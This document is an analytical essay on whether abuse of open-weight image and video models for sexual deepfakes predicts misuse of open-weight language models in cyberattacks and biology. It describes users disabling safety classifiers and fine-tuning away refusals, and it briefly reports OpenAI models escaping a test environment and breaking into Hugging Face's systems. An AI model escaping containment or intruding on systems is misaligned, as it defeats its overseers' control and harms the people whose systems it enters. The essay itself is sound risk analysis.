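# Where the generative media precedent fails as a guide to open-weight language models

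## What happened after image and video models were released openly

Since August 2022, several companies have released open-weight models that make pictures or video. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model because its weights, the numbers it acquires in training, are available to the public. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and people reach it through a website or programming interface, so the developer can log their requests, refuse some of them or cut off the account. Some of the people who downloaded the image and video models have used them to make sexual images of real people, most of them women and girls, without their consent. This is the best-documented case of harm from openly released AI, and people cite it as a precedent in a dispute over open-weight language models that may be able to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

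### How people change a model after its release

Most image generators of the period are diffusion models. Developers add noise to captioned pictures and train the model to remove it. The trained model can then start from pure noise and produce, step by step, a picture that fits a written request. Training such a model from scratch takes a great deal of computing power, but modifying a trained one does not. In fine-tuning, a user trains the model a little further on a small set of examples so that it learns a style, an object or a face. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a lighter method that leaves the original parameters frozen and trains a small number of extra ones (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026, *From Celebrities to Anyone*). This produces an adapter, a small file that works only with the base model. Fine-tuned copies and adapters are both called derivative models, and people post them online for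 others to use.

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm. A developer can filter the training data so that the model learns little about a subject, train a language model to refuse certain requests, or run separate software that screens the model's inputs and outputs. Users of a closed service can't change any of these. Once the weights are public, users can run the model on their own machines and switch off the screening software. Filtering the training data holds up better, because the user has to teach the model what it missed.

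### From DALL·E 2 to the nudifier apps

In April 2022, OpenAI presented DALL·E 2, a model that could turn a sentence into a nearly photographic picture, and kept it closed. OpenAI had removed the most explicit pictures from the training data. According to its announcement page, *DALL·E 2*, it also used techniques to prevent photorealistic faces of real people, filtered written prompts and uploaded pictures, and monitored use with both software and staff. Access widened slowly. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the company started with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, then let in 1,000 people a week. Anyone could sign up and start at once from September, and by then more than 1.5 million people were making over two million pictures a day. Researchers later got the model to produce some explicit pictures, but Kamachee, Casper and colleagues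 write in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) that they know of no evidence that anyone succeeded in using it at scale to make sexual images of particular people.

Stability AI, a startup founded in 2020, took the opposite course. In August 2022 it gave its own image generator, Stable Diffusion, to a little over a thousand researchers. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) noted that the model lacked DALL·E 2's filters against pictures of public figures. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew reported that autumn, in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, that someone leaked the weights a few days before the planned release. The public release followed on 22 August. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022), the programmer Willison described the model as something like DALL·E with one crucial difference: "they released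 the whole thing".

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with some safeguards. Its *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes a licence that made users responsible for ethical and legal use, and a classifier, on by default, that removed unwanted images and whose settings users could "readily" adjust. Kamachee and colleagues judge that neither was a substantial obstacle to misuse. Nobody can enforce terms of use on strangers who already have the file, and users could easily disable the classifier. The company had also done little to prevent misuse earlier in development. It trained the first versions on loosely curated web data that contained pornography and some child sexual abuse material, and it published no account of testing the model for sexual misuse.

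Early abuse of Stable Diffusion fell mostly on celebrities. A general image model cannot reliably reproduce a face that rarely appears in its training data, which gave private people some protection. DreamBooth removed this protection in September 2022. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google and Boston University, showed that fine-tuning a model on three to five photographs of a subject could teach it to depict that subject in whatever scene the user described. The thirty test subjects were harmless (backpacks, soft toys, dogs, cats), and training took about five minutes on a single high-end chip. Outside programmers soon published a free version for Stable Diffusion. Kamachee and colleagues point out that a few social media pictures or school yearbook photographs were then enough to target someone who wasn't famous.

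Within months of the models' release, volunteers had written interfaces that needed no programming and had fine-tuned many variants on explicit pictures. Kamachee and colleagues trace a supply chain with four main links. A developer such as Stability AI trains a model and publishes the weights. A host, typically Hugging Face or Civitai (websites where people share models), stores them and makes them easy to find. A modifier downloads the model, fine-tunes it or adds an adapter, and uploads the result, which another modifier may then change further. An app builder wraps a modified model in a simple service. The best-known of these services are "nudifier" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude and require no skill to use. Some people run the models at home instead of using an app.

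Responsibility is divided along the chain. The company that trained the model did not build the app, and the app builder may never have dealt with the company. Casper and colleagues made this complaint in 2022, noting that Stability AI never had to accept OpenAI's terms of use for DALL·E 2, and neither did anyone who used Stable Diffusion. Intervention looks easiest at the hosts, but their results have been mixed. In May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned models designed to reproduce real people. Users then organised to save more than 5,000 of them and reupload them to Hugging Face. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) found nearly 24,000 image models across eight sites that were advertised for uses the hosts prohibit or restrict, including copyright infringement as well as sexual material.

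### The same course with video

Video generators reached a similar point about three years after image generators. OpenAI, Google and the startup Runway kept theirs closed, but in February 2025 the Chinese technology group Alibaba (2025) announced that it had made four versions of its Wan 2.1 model free to download, the smallest of which could produce a five-second clip on a standard laptop in about four minutes. Hobbyists took up the model for pornography in roughly a day, according to 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine*. By then, modified versions made for that purpose were on Civitai, and members of a group devoted to non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of real people were discussing how good the model was.

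Wan became the dominant open model for sexual video. Kamachee and colleagues compared ten popular families of open video models and found that Wan 2.x accounted for about 40 per cent of the search results for such models on explicit Reddit forums, and about 62 per cent of those for explicit models on Civitai and an archive of it. Search results are a rough measure of use, and these covered sexual content of every kind, so the researchers had to assume that a model's use for pornography in general reflects its use against real people. Direct evidence also points to Wan. Cui and colleagues collected sexual deepfakes from the anonymous forum 4chan over 41 days in early 2026 and attributed about two thirds of the videos to it. They attributed a little over two fifths of the still images to the Stable Diffusion family, the largest share, but that figure is approximate because it relies on a commercial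 detector's estimate of the source model.

The precautions had not improved much since 2022. Alibaba's technical report for Wan 2.1 devoted one sentence to filtering sexual content from training data. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to the developers of all ten model families to ask about safeguards and received a single brief reply. Alibaba has since become more guarded with its best models, whatever its reasons. Atlas Cloud, which rents out access to video models, lists Wan 2.2, from July 2025, as the last flagship with public weights; four later generations have been available only as a service, although Alibaba still publishes the weights of some smaller tools and the older models remain on users' computers.

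### Who was harmed

The victims are overwhelmingly women and girls. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found that 96 per cent of nearly 35,000 downloadable deepfake tools on one platform targeted identifiable women, according to ASIS International's *Researchers*. Children are also victims, when offenders turn photographs of them into abuse imagery and when developers train models on pictures of past abuse. In early 2025 police made dozens of arrests connected with one international community that dealt in AI-generated child abuse imagery.

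Private people now appear to make up a large share of the targets. In the 4chan material, 55.8 per cent of the items showed people who were not celebrities, against 4.7 per cent in earlier research. Cui and colleagues read this as a real shift, and cheaper tools would explain it. Some of the gap must come from where researchers looked, since a prominent site in the earlier work allowed only celebrities as subjects, while 4chan users openly ask for images of people they know. The automatic classifier that separated celebrities from other people was also only 88 per cent accurate in a check on 100 images. Even allowing generously for both problems, private people are plainly no longer a marginal group.

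Sexual deepfakes harm their victims even when nobody believes they are real. Casper and colleagues describe a journalist who received death threats from strangers after a fabricated sexual video of her spread online. Someone published her home address, and she stopped writing for months. Her case is older than Stable Diffusion, but the harm takes the same form now. Other victims have lost work, and some have killed themselves. The headline of Hadero (2023), *A.I. race prompts fears of deepfake porn proliferating*, describes the effect with the words "it's forever ruined you". Police sometimes told women who reported such images to "go offline".

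### Why this became the standard example

Arguments about releasing AI models usually lack a control group, but image generators provided something close to one. Two generators of comparable ability appeared within five months of each other, one closed and one open, and abuse was concentrated around the open one. Its release in August 2022 makes it possible to compare abuse before and after. Because the images depict real people, victims can recognise themselves, complain and go to the police.

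Casper, Christoffersen and Yew warned almost at once that the problem could extend beyond image generators. They faulted Stability AI for a careless release, and OpenAI for publishing enough about DALL·E 2 to help and encourage imitators while barely mentioning them in its risk report. They conceded that image generators able to produce such material were probably coming anyway, but thought that even a delay would have given law and safety research time to catch up. They worried more about what would happen "if and when" others copied and openly released stronger systems, including future versions of GPT, OpenAI's line of language models. Stephen Casper also co-wrote *Video Deepfake Abuse*, so the early warning and the later history are not independent sources.

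The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of open release, because DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1 differed in their training data too. Stability AI filtered adult content out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and people making explicit pictures had little use for that model even though it was also released openly. Closed models can fail badly too. In late December 2025, users of Grok, the closed model of Elon Musk's company xAI, used its image-editing feature to make sexualised images of real people, at a peak of 7,751 an hour. xAI could still change its service, whereas Stability AI had no comparable way to correct the copies of Stable Diffusion that other people held.

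### The language models of mid-2026

In 2022 nobody could say when an openly released language model would be strong enough for the warning to matter. By the summer of 2026 Chinese developers were releasing models that made this a practical question. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes two of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI launched in July, promising to publish the weights on the 27th. One independent ranking put Kimi K3 third among all models, open or closed, though Moonshot said it still trailed the best proprietary ones. The UK's AI Security Institute had just estimated, based on a group of models from April, that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier.

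In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to find software vulnerabilities. It reported a score of 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of that skill, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai considered the model capable enough to justify holding back the weights for two weeks of further testing, and acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used them once they were public. The company presented the release as a gift to defenders, with some grounds. When OpenAI models escaped from a test environment that July and broke into Hugging Face's systems, the safeguards on closed American models blocked analysis of the attack, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 logged events in hours.

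Officials in Washington spoke of sanctions and of the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Their public complaint in July was distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, which they regard as theft of American technology. Misuse was not their stated reason. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) relays Axios reporting that officials also considered procurement limits and security warnings. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no Entity List action against the developers by mid-October. In November Reuters reported a milder idea, described in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Companies that use Chinese models would have to disclose it on their websites, including Airbnb, which runs its customer service agent on an Alibaba model.

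Uren opposes an outright ban, but he expects that as capable open-weight models keep appearing, someone will remove their safeguards, much as users of Stable Diffusion switched off its classifier in 2022. The question for governments and developers is how much they can learn from the aftermath of that release about what would follow.

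## Three readings of the media record

People draw three lessons from what happened after Stable Diffusion. Some expect open-weight language models to follow the same course, and want developers and hosting sites to prepare for it. Others note that researchers could show the harm from image models with data, and want equally good evidence before governments restrict language models. Still others distrust the precedent, because a society can notice and respond to a wave of deepfakes but might not get that chance with a biological attack. Each lesson implies a different rule about what a developer must do before publishing a model's weights.

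### A warning about what people do with open models

Kamachee and colleagues make the fullest case that companies' choices before release predictably shape later misuse. Their best evidence comes from three generations of Stable Diffusion. After users complained about the filtered version 2.0, its developer appears to have returned to training on adult material for SDXL, released in July 2023. On Civitai, searches for three explicit terms returned at least 179,345 results for the unfiltered 1.x versions, 128 for 2.x and more than 300,000 for SDXL. The versions differ in design, and users disliked 2.0 for other reasons, such as its poor imitations of celebrities and artists. The searches also cover all explicit pictures, including those of people who do not exist. These complications are unlikely to explain a gap of more than a thousandfold.

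The case for extending the media precedent to language models starts from the fact that developers lose control of both kinds of model on release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites the modified image models that became the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and the thousands of text models that people have already fine-tuned to disable safeguards. In his late 2025 talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper invited his audience to search Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated", two labels for models that someone has modified to remove their tendency to refuse requests. The search turned up about 7,000 models.

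People already strip safeguards from language models, but it is less certain that mass abuse will follow. Demand for fake nudes was large from the start, and an image does harm as soon as someone posts it, whereas a text answer about a pathogen does harm only once someone acts on it.

People who read the record this way want protection in place before release. In 2022 Casper and colleagues proposed that developers who release an AI system to the public should narrow what it can do in a way that others cannot easily reverse, limit who can use it, and explain honestly why the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The later papers turn these conditions into specific steps. Developers should filter harmful material out of the training data, train the model to resist tampering, test it after deliberately trying to make it harmful, and widen access in stages. Hosting sites should look for models made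 for abuse and take them down. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten popular video model families, and none came with a report of testing after hostile fine-tuning. In April 2025 Arkansas wrote a version of this approach into law. Its attorney general can sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the developer had no reasonable safeguards.

Kamachee and colleagues reject the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument that one company's precautions achieve little while people can download another company's unsafe model. They cite research on digital piracy, in which legal sales rose by 11 to 14 per cent after search engines removed links to pirated copies, even though determined users could still find them. Many people who make deepfakes are teenagers with little skill, and a small obstacle stops a good number of them.

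That reply is convincing for deepfakes because many people each contribute to the total harm, so deterring most of them prevents most of it. It applies poorly to biological weapons, where one person who persists matters more than a hundred who give up. Precautions would still help, but they would have to be much harder to bypass. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make this laborious.

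Kamachee and colleagues say their findings do not show that open-weight models are harmful on balance, and they think powerful ones are probably inevitable.

### A demand for evidence

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, instead start by asking how much harm an open model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, web search and older tools. They call this the marginal risk. Without measuring it, they argue, two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same fact. For example, one person may be alarmed that a language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, while another may point out that the same information is on the internet.

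Their paper is the main source for the view that fear of image models is justified but fear of language models is not yet. But the researchers behind these papers overlap. Bommasani, Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and Peter Henderson also helped to write *Open Technical Problems*, and Stella Biderman co-wrote both Kapoor's paper and Kamachee's.

The method has six steps, which Kapoor and colleagues adapted from computer security and worked through for NCII.

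1. Identify the threat, including who would do the harm and with what resources. For NCII, individuals and groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram make sexual images of people they know and of public figures.
2. Establish how much of the harm happens without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and users of a Telegram bot running on older techniques had made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
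3. Establish what defences exist. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates removal across several of them. Attempts to control the software were unlikely to be enough, since it had spread widely and ran on ordinary computers.
4. Look for evidence that open models add something. Users can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and people without any expertise can then use the result much more easily than Photoshop. Kapoor and colleagues also cite several real incidents with identifiable victims.
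5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition. Image models run on a phone or a laptop, so stopping their spread is not feasible, but hosts can remove the models that people have tailored for NCII.
6. State what remains uncertain. Old models will stay in use however well developers protect new ones, and abusers can move to small, anonymous or encrypted platforms.

They conclude that open models add considerable risk of NCII and that good defences seem hard to find. Later figures are consistent with this. Kamachee and colleagues report that the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. These figures include written guides to grooming as well as images, and they do not separate open models from closed ones, a comparison that is part of the fourth step. A report by the NTIA, the US government's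 telecommunications agency, notes that the fake sexual images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed model. One case is weak evidence about rates, however, and the agency also describes significant increases in AI-made abuse imagery since open models appeared.

Kapoor and colleagues graded seven published studies of misuse against their six steps, and only one, a study of generated media, completed them all. By contrast, a 2023 study of biological risk did not address four of the steps, including the existing level of risk and the amount that open models add. Kapoor and colleagues noted that such gaps do not make a study wrong, only insufficient as evidence of added risk.

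The six questions give a mixed result when applied to biological weapons today. The possible attackers differ widely, and a state laboratory has far less use for a chatbot than a disturbed individual does. On existing risk, much of the relevant information is already public. On existing defences, companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers ask for, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, want those checks to be more rigorous. On added risk, Kapoor and colleagues could cite two studies from early 2024 which found that language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information for an attack.

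Models have improved a great deal since then. A forum post from early 2026, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, quotes a score of about 87 per cent for OpenAI's o1 on a test of knowledge relevant to weapons, against 60 per cent for human experts. The test does not measure what a novice could do with that knowledge in a laboratory.

Defence against a pandemic weapon looks harder than defence against NCII. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a capable model could help someone turn a pandemic virus into a weapon quickly, while defence would take years even in the best case, as the American Covid vaccine programme did. The uncertainty is also much larger. A writer for the newsletter Forward Future suspects that models add less than Amodei supposes, because the hard part is hands-on skill and knowledge of failures that nobody writes up,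 but concedes that this is the weakest point in the case against Amodei.

The two cases differ in how researchers can measure added risk. They settled the question for non-consensual intimate imagery by finding victims and counting images and models. Nobody proposes counting attacks to settle it for biological weapons, so the evidence has to come from trials in which people attempt parts of the work with and without a model, which is a less direct measure of harm.

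### From the method to the industry letter

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, is more skeptical of the predictions themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and some commentators feared that an open-weight equivalent would arrive before anyone had secured the world's software. Lambert replied in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that they were combining many separate unknowns into one broad policy that could weaken defenders. He recalled that people had voiced the same fears when OpenAI held back GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, he also objected that weights are of limited use to an attacker who lacks the computing power and supporting software to run them well. The GPT-2 episode is a fair warning against alarm, but it is a weak guide to models that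 are so much more capable.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and teacher of machine learning, thinks the evidence already favours openness. His July 2026 letter in The Batch, *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, cites Hugging Face's use of an open Chinese model to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's models. Ng argues that the incident shows how open models make cyber defence easier, and he accuses closed-model companies of lobbying to hamstring their competitors. The example is good, but it is a single incident, and anyone who wants the risks measured should want the benefits measured too.

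Companies across the industry took up this position on 24 July in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose 25 initial signatories included Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traced the campaign to the debut of Kimi K3 and listed Google and OpenAI among the companies that had signed by 27 July. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answer that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that closed systems can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that flaws are found faster when more people can look for them. They ask for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" and want governments to avoid premature restrictions.

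The harms from image models plainly meet that standard. Hugging Face, one of the signatories, has hosted models made to produce NCII of real people. Black Forest Labs, another signatory, makes Flux, which Kamachee and colleagues name, along with Stable Diffusion, as a main source of sexual deepfakes. Yet the letter contains nothing about images, or about which protections its signatories would accept where someone has demonstrated harm.

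Both sides have financial interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while closed-model companies gain if regulators make things harder for open ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports a charge by David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, that safety rules could entrench the largest firms. These interests are a reason to check the claims carefully, but they don't show which claims are true.

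On this reading, developers should publish a model unless somebody can show that it adds serious risk, and the law should target the people who misuse it. Kapoor and colleagues think a crackdown on models tailored for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is feasible and warranted. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act also targets misuse, since it applies to people and platforms that spread intimate images without consent and not to model developers.

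### What the comparison can miss

Kapoor and colleagues list several limits of their method. It offers no way to weigh the benefits of a release against the risk, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether a release should go ahead. It also leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of.

Another problem is that if developers compare each new model only with what is already available, every release can seem to add little risk while the total keeps rising. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international group of experts, warns of this "boiling frog" problem. For example, if each of ten releases raises the chance of some harm by a tenth relative to the tools before it, each increase looks modest, but the chance ends up about 2.6 times what it was. Developers can track the total increase by comparing each model with a fixed baseline as well as with the latest tools.

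Özcan and colleagues see this problem in OpenAI's 2025 release of gpt-oss, an open-weight language model. Before the release, staff fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Özcan and colleagues call this approach sensible but object that it relied on a changing standard, internal to the company and without outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and published no comparable tests.

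By late 2026 Z.ai, a developer of open-weight models, had adopted the method and changed it in a framework produced with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the comparison with existing tools and closed models and uses it to decide how much testing a model needs, with the most scrutiny for an open model that would surpass the closed frontier. It also recommends that developers test a model after a skilled team has fine-tuned it for harm, and that they periodically review the total risk added by successive releases.

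Models then fall into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even for copies stripped of safeguards and maliciously modified, and the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages or to approved users, and in the red zone it suspends the release. Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because the open model's developer has fewer ways to contain it. They cite the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example, though this is Z.ai's account of its own conduct.

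A developer that follows the framework has to estimate in advance what the worst users could do, rather than wait for demonstrated harm. If the estimate is wrong and the model belongs in the red zone, the developer cannot take the weights back, so Tse and colleagues can only suggest that the rest of society respond.

### A poor guide to catastrophe

The remaining case concerns catastrophic misuse, meaning deliberate use of a model that leads to mass casualties or damage on a national scale. No single author appears to state it whole. Assembled from several, it goes like this:

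1. Releasing a technology and learning from the results is safe only if the early harms are small enough to bear, visible, quickly traced to their source, and correctable before worse ones follow.
2. The harms from open image and video models roughly met these conditions.
3. An open-weight language model could bring catastrophic misuse within reach of people who could not manage it with the tools they already have.
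4. Catastrophic misuse would not meet the conditions. One case could be enormous, people might not see it coming or be able to trace it to a model, and nobody could withdraw the model afterwards.
5. So the experience with media models does not show that developers can safely release capable language models and learn from the results.

Özcan and colleagues come closest to the opening premise. They fear that the dangers of open-weight models may become clear only after a major misuse, and they call each new release without better safeguards an uncontrolled experiment on the public.

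The second premise is the least secure. The harm is small only in the sense that each incident usually involves one victim or a few. Neither the total harm nor the effect on the people in the images can be called small. Correction has also been poor, since users saved thousands of banned models from Civitai and uploaded them elsewhere. But the conclusion holds even if this premise is false. The premise explains why the media record might look reassuring to someone deciding about language models. If learning from release failed even with pictures, the record is less reassuring still, and the argument becomes closer to Casper and Kamachee's.

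The fourth premise has broader support. *Open Technical Problems*, whose writers include four people from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats irreversible spread, tampering and the absence of monitoring as the central difficulties of open release. Tse and colleagues add that a developer cannot see patterns of abuse in models it no longer controls, or trace a particular misuse to its source. The early 2026 forum post examines the defences in Amodei's January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, and finds that most of them fail for open models because they depend on dangerous people being unable to get the weights. Its author still calls open models a public good and does not favour regulating them today.

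Amodei accepts only parts of the argument, and he came to them through cyberattacks and biology rather than images. Reports that US officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, followed by the industry letter, had led some people to accuse Anthropic of wanting such a ban to protect its business. In the statement Anthropic published in reply, he wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will have the most powerful AI, a risk that does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. His second is misuse, and he thinks open-weight models potentially carry more of this risk than closed ones because developers lose control of them on release. He argues that banning American businesses from using these models would not help,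 since terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei asks instead for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He wants the tests to cover cyber risks, biological risks and the model's alignment. He also wants them to include China, which he thinks has its own reasons to fear AI-made biological weapons. He agrees with the industry letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, but disagrees that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks testing should determine whether open models are riskier.

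That last demand sounds much like Kapoor's. Both sides want measurements, but they disagree about what developers may do until those exist. Under the industry letter's proposal, a developer may publish until someone demonstrates harm. Under Amodei's proposal, a capable model has to pass tests first. Özcan and colleagues would go further for the most advanced systems, releasing some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. A strict reading of the numbered argument supports some rule of this type, but it does not establish how strict the rule should be. It also gives no reason to restrict the great majority of open models, which could not help with a catastrophe.

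These people disagree mostly over factual claims about language models, including how large a single misuse could be and whether anyone would see it and trace it in time. Forward Future's doubt about hands-on skill concerns the third premise, how much an attacker must still do after the model has answered. The letter's signatories and Amodei disagree about whether defenders with their own open models could repair the damage fast enough to make up for nobody being able to recall the weights. Casper and Kamachee also rely on two patterns from the media record, the quick removal of safeguards and the dominance of modified copies. Either pattern could change when the model is a hundred times larger and needs a rack of specialised chips to run.

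## How large a single misuse could be

The argument that image models are a poor guide to catastrophe is that one misuse of an image model usually hurts one person or a few, whereas one misuse of a capable language model might hurt millions. Most of the evidence for harm on that larger scale comes from epidemics and cyberattacks that did not involve AI.

### Harm that adds up and harm that multiplies

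Someone who makes a sexual deepfake chooses a target, makes the picture and posts it. To harm a second person, they have to do it again. Apps make each repetition quicker, and one app builder can serve thousands of customers, but someone still has to choose each victim. The number of victims therefore roughly tracks the number of offenders multiplied by the number of people each one targets. Strangers can copy a finished image, which harms the person in it further but does not add victims.

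An epidemic can keep growing even if whoever released the pathogen does nothing more. If each infected person infects two others, one case becomes two, then four, and the number of new cases passes a million at the twentieth step. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can grow in the same way. Growth stops when the pathogen or worm runs out of targets or when people block its spread, so the size of the event depends far more on those limits than on the number of attackers.

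Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, argue that nobody should compare deaths from infectious disease with deaths from car accidents, heart attacks or falls from ladders. Accidents happen more or less independently, so the yearly total rarely changes much. Deepfake abuse is closer to accidents in this respect, although its total can rise quickly as tools spread. Even the sharp rise in reports of child abuse material involving generative AI required wrongdoing by many people.

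### What a heavy tail means

A distribution of losses has a heavy tail when a few extreme events account for most of the total. The standard model is the power law. For events larger than some minimum size x_m, the chance that an event X exceeds a size x is

P(X > x) = (x_m / x)^a

The exponent a sets how quickly events become rarer as their size increases. An event ten times larger is 10^a times less likely, so with a = 3 it is a thousand times less likely, and with a = 1.1 only about thirteen times.

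When a is greater than 1, the largest fraction p of events accounts for a share p^(1 − 1/a) of all losses. With a = 3, the largest 1 per cent of events (p = 0.01) accounts for 0.01^0.667, or about 5 per cent, of losses, so someone who had never seen those events would still have a good idea of the total. With a = 1.1, the share is 0.01^0.091, or about 66 per cent, and the same person would have missed about two thirds of the harm.

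If the exponent a is 1 or less, the formula gives an infinite average. Events become at most ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, so each tenfold range of sizes adds at least as much to the average as the one below it, and the formula has no upper limit on size. The world's population and economy do limit real losses, but with an exponent this low, the average of past events is still a poor forecast because the next record-breaking event can change it greatly.

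### The record of epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb collected death toll estimates for 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median epidemic killed 76,000 people, but a handful of disasters such as the Black Death raised the mean to 4.9 million. Their estimate corresponds to a = 0.62, so an epidemic ten times deadlier is only about four times rarer. One standard error either way gives values between roughly 0.5 and 0.9. After allowing for the fact that no epidemic can kill more people than are alive, they arrived at a mean of 7 million, so by their estimate the historical average understates the risk.

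Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same data and found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, fits equally well and has a finite average. The power-law exponent also kept rising as he raised the minimum epidemic size, which would not happen with a true power law. The power law did as well as the log-normal only among the 21 epidemics with more than about 350,000 deaths.

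This dispute matters for calculating an average, but less for a decision about release. Even under the log-normal curve that Corral fitted, cut off at today's world population, the worst 1 per cent of epidemics cause about three quarters of all deaths. Under either curve, most epidemics are a poor guide to the size of the worst one.

These were natural epidemics, and many struck before modern medicine, so a deliberate release might behave differently. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, studied a lone attacker or very small group who engineers a virus. He estimated about a one-in-five chance that such an attack "takes off" into an epidemic, and 2.5 million deaths if it does, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. No single recorded misuse of generative media has killed even 100,000 people.

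### NotPetya and the record of cyberattacks

In June 2017 the Russian military released NotPetya, malware that encrypted the data on infected machines and left it useless. It spread through a flaw in Microsoft software that had become public when someone leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, and it reached about 200,000 computers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week Review* (2018). Ukraine was the main target and suffered 80 per cent of the damage, according to a security firm's estimate cited in Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The malware also spread abroad, where the Danish shipping company Maersk alone lost about $300 million. The White House called it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history".

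NotPetya was probably not the costliest cyberattack. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) compiles estimates for 24 cyber catastrophes since 1998, each costing at least $800 million in 2025 prices. It puts NotPetya at $10 billion, or $13 billion after inflation, which ranks it about tenth. The email worms SoBig (2003) and MyDoom (2004) cost around $73 billion each and together make up about two fifths of the total for all 24. These figures are rough, since published estimates for NotPetya run from $3 billion to $57 billion, and many of the older numbers come from one security firm that critics accused of spreading fear.

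Several studies have fitted curves to cyber losses and found exponents as low as those for epidemics. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found a = 0.7 for the number of personal identities lost per incident. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) reports that losses between 2008 and 2020 mostly followed distributions with an infinite mean, regardless of business sector.

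Because large events are scarce, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) studied small ones in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*. They used a language model to group insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 by incident, and found more than 150 incidents with several victims each, including four catastrophes from Johansmeyer's list. They used the number of victims as a stand-in for cost and found a = 0.74, which means an event ten times larger is about 5.5 times rarer. If the same curve continues upwards, an event a hundred times the size of the largest in their data, costing perhaps $200 billion, should happen about once every 206 years.

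That figure is very uncertain. Across 10,000 resamplings of the data, the return period had a standard deviation of 621 years, three times the estimate. Two curves with thinner tails fitted slightly better, but not significantly. A simple power law also leaves out how people react as an attack unfolds. During NotPetya, for example, companies that the malware had not yet reached switched off their computers.

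Losses of this size would be bad but familiar, since five natural disasters in the past twenty years cost more than $100 billion each, according to Henderson and colleagues. Johansmeyer concludes that no cyberattack has yet changed a society, and he is skeptical of scenarios such as one from the insurance market Lloyd's of London, in which an attack on the financial system costs $3.5 trillion over five years. So the claim that a single misuse could be catastrophic is better supported for biology than for cyberattacks.

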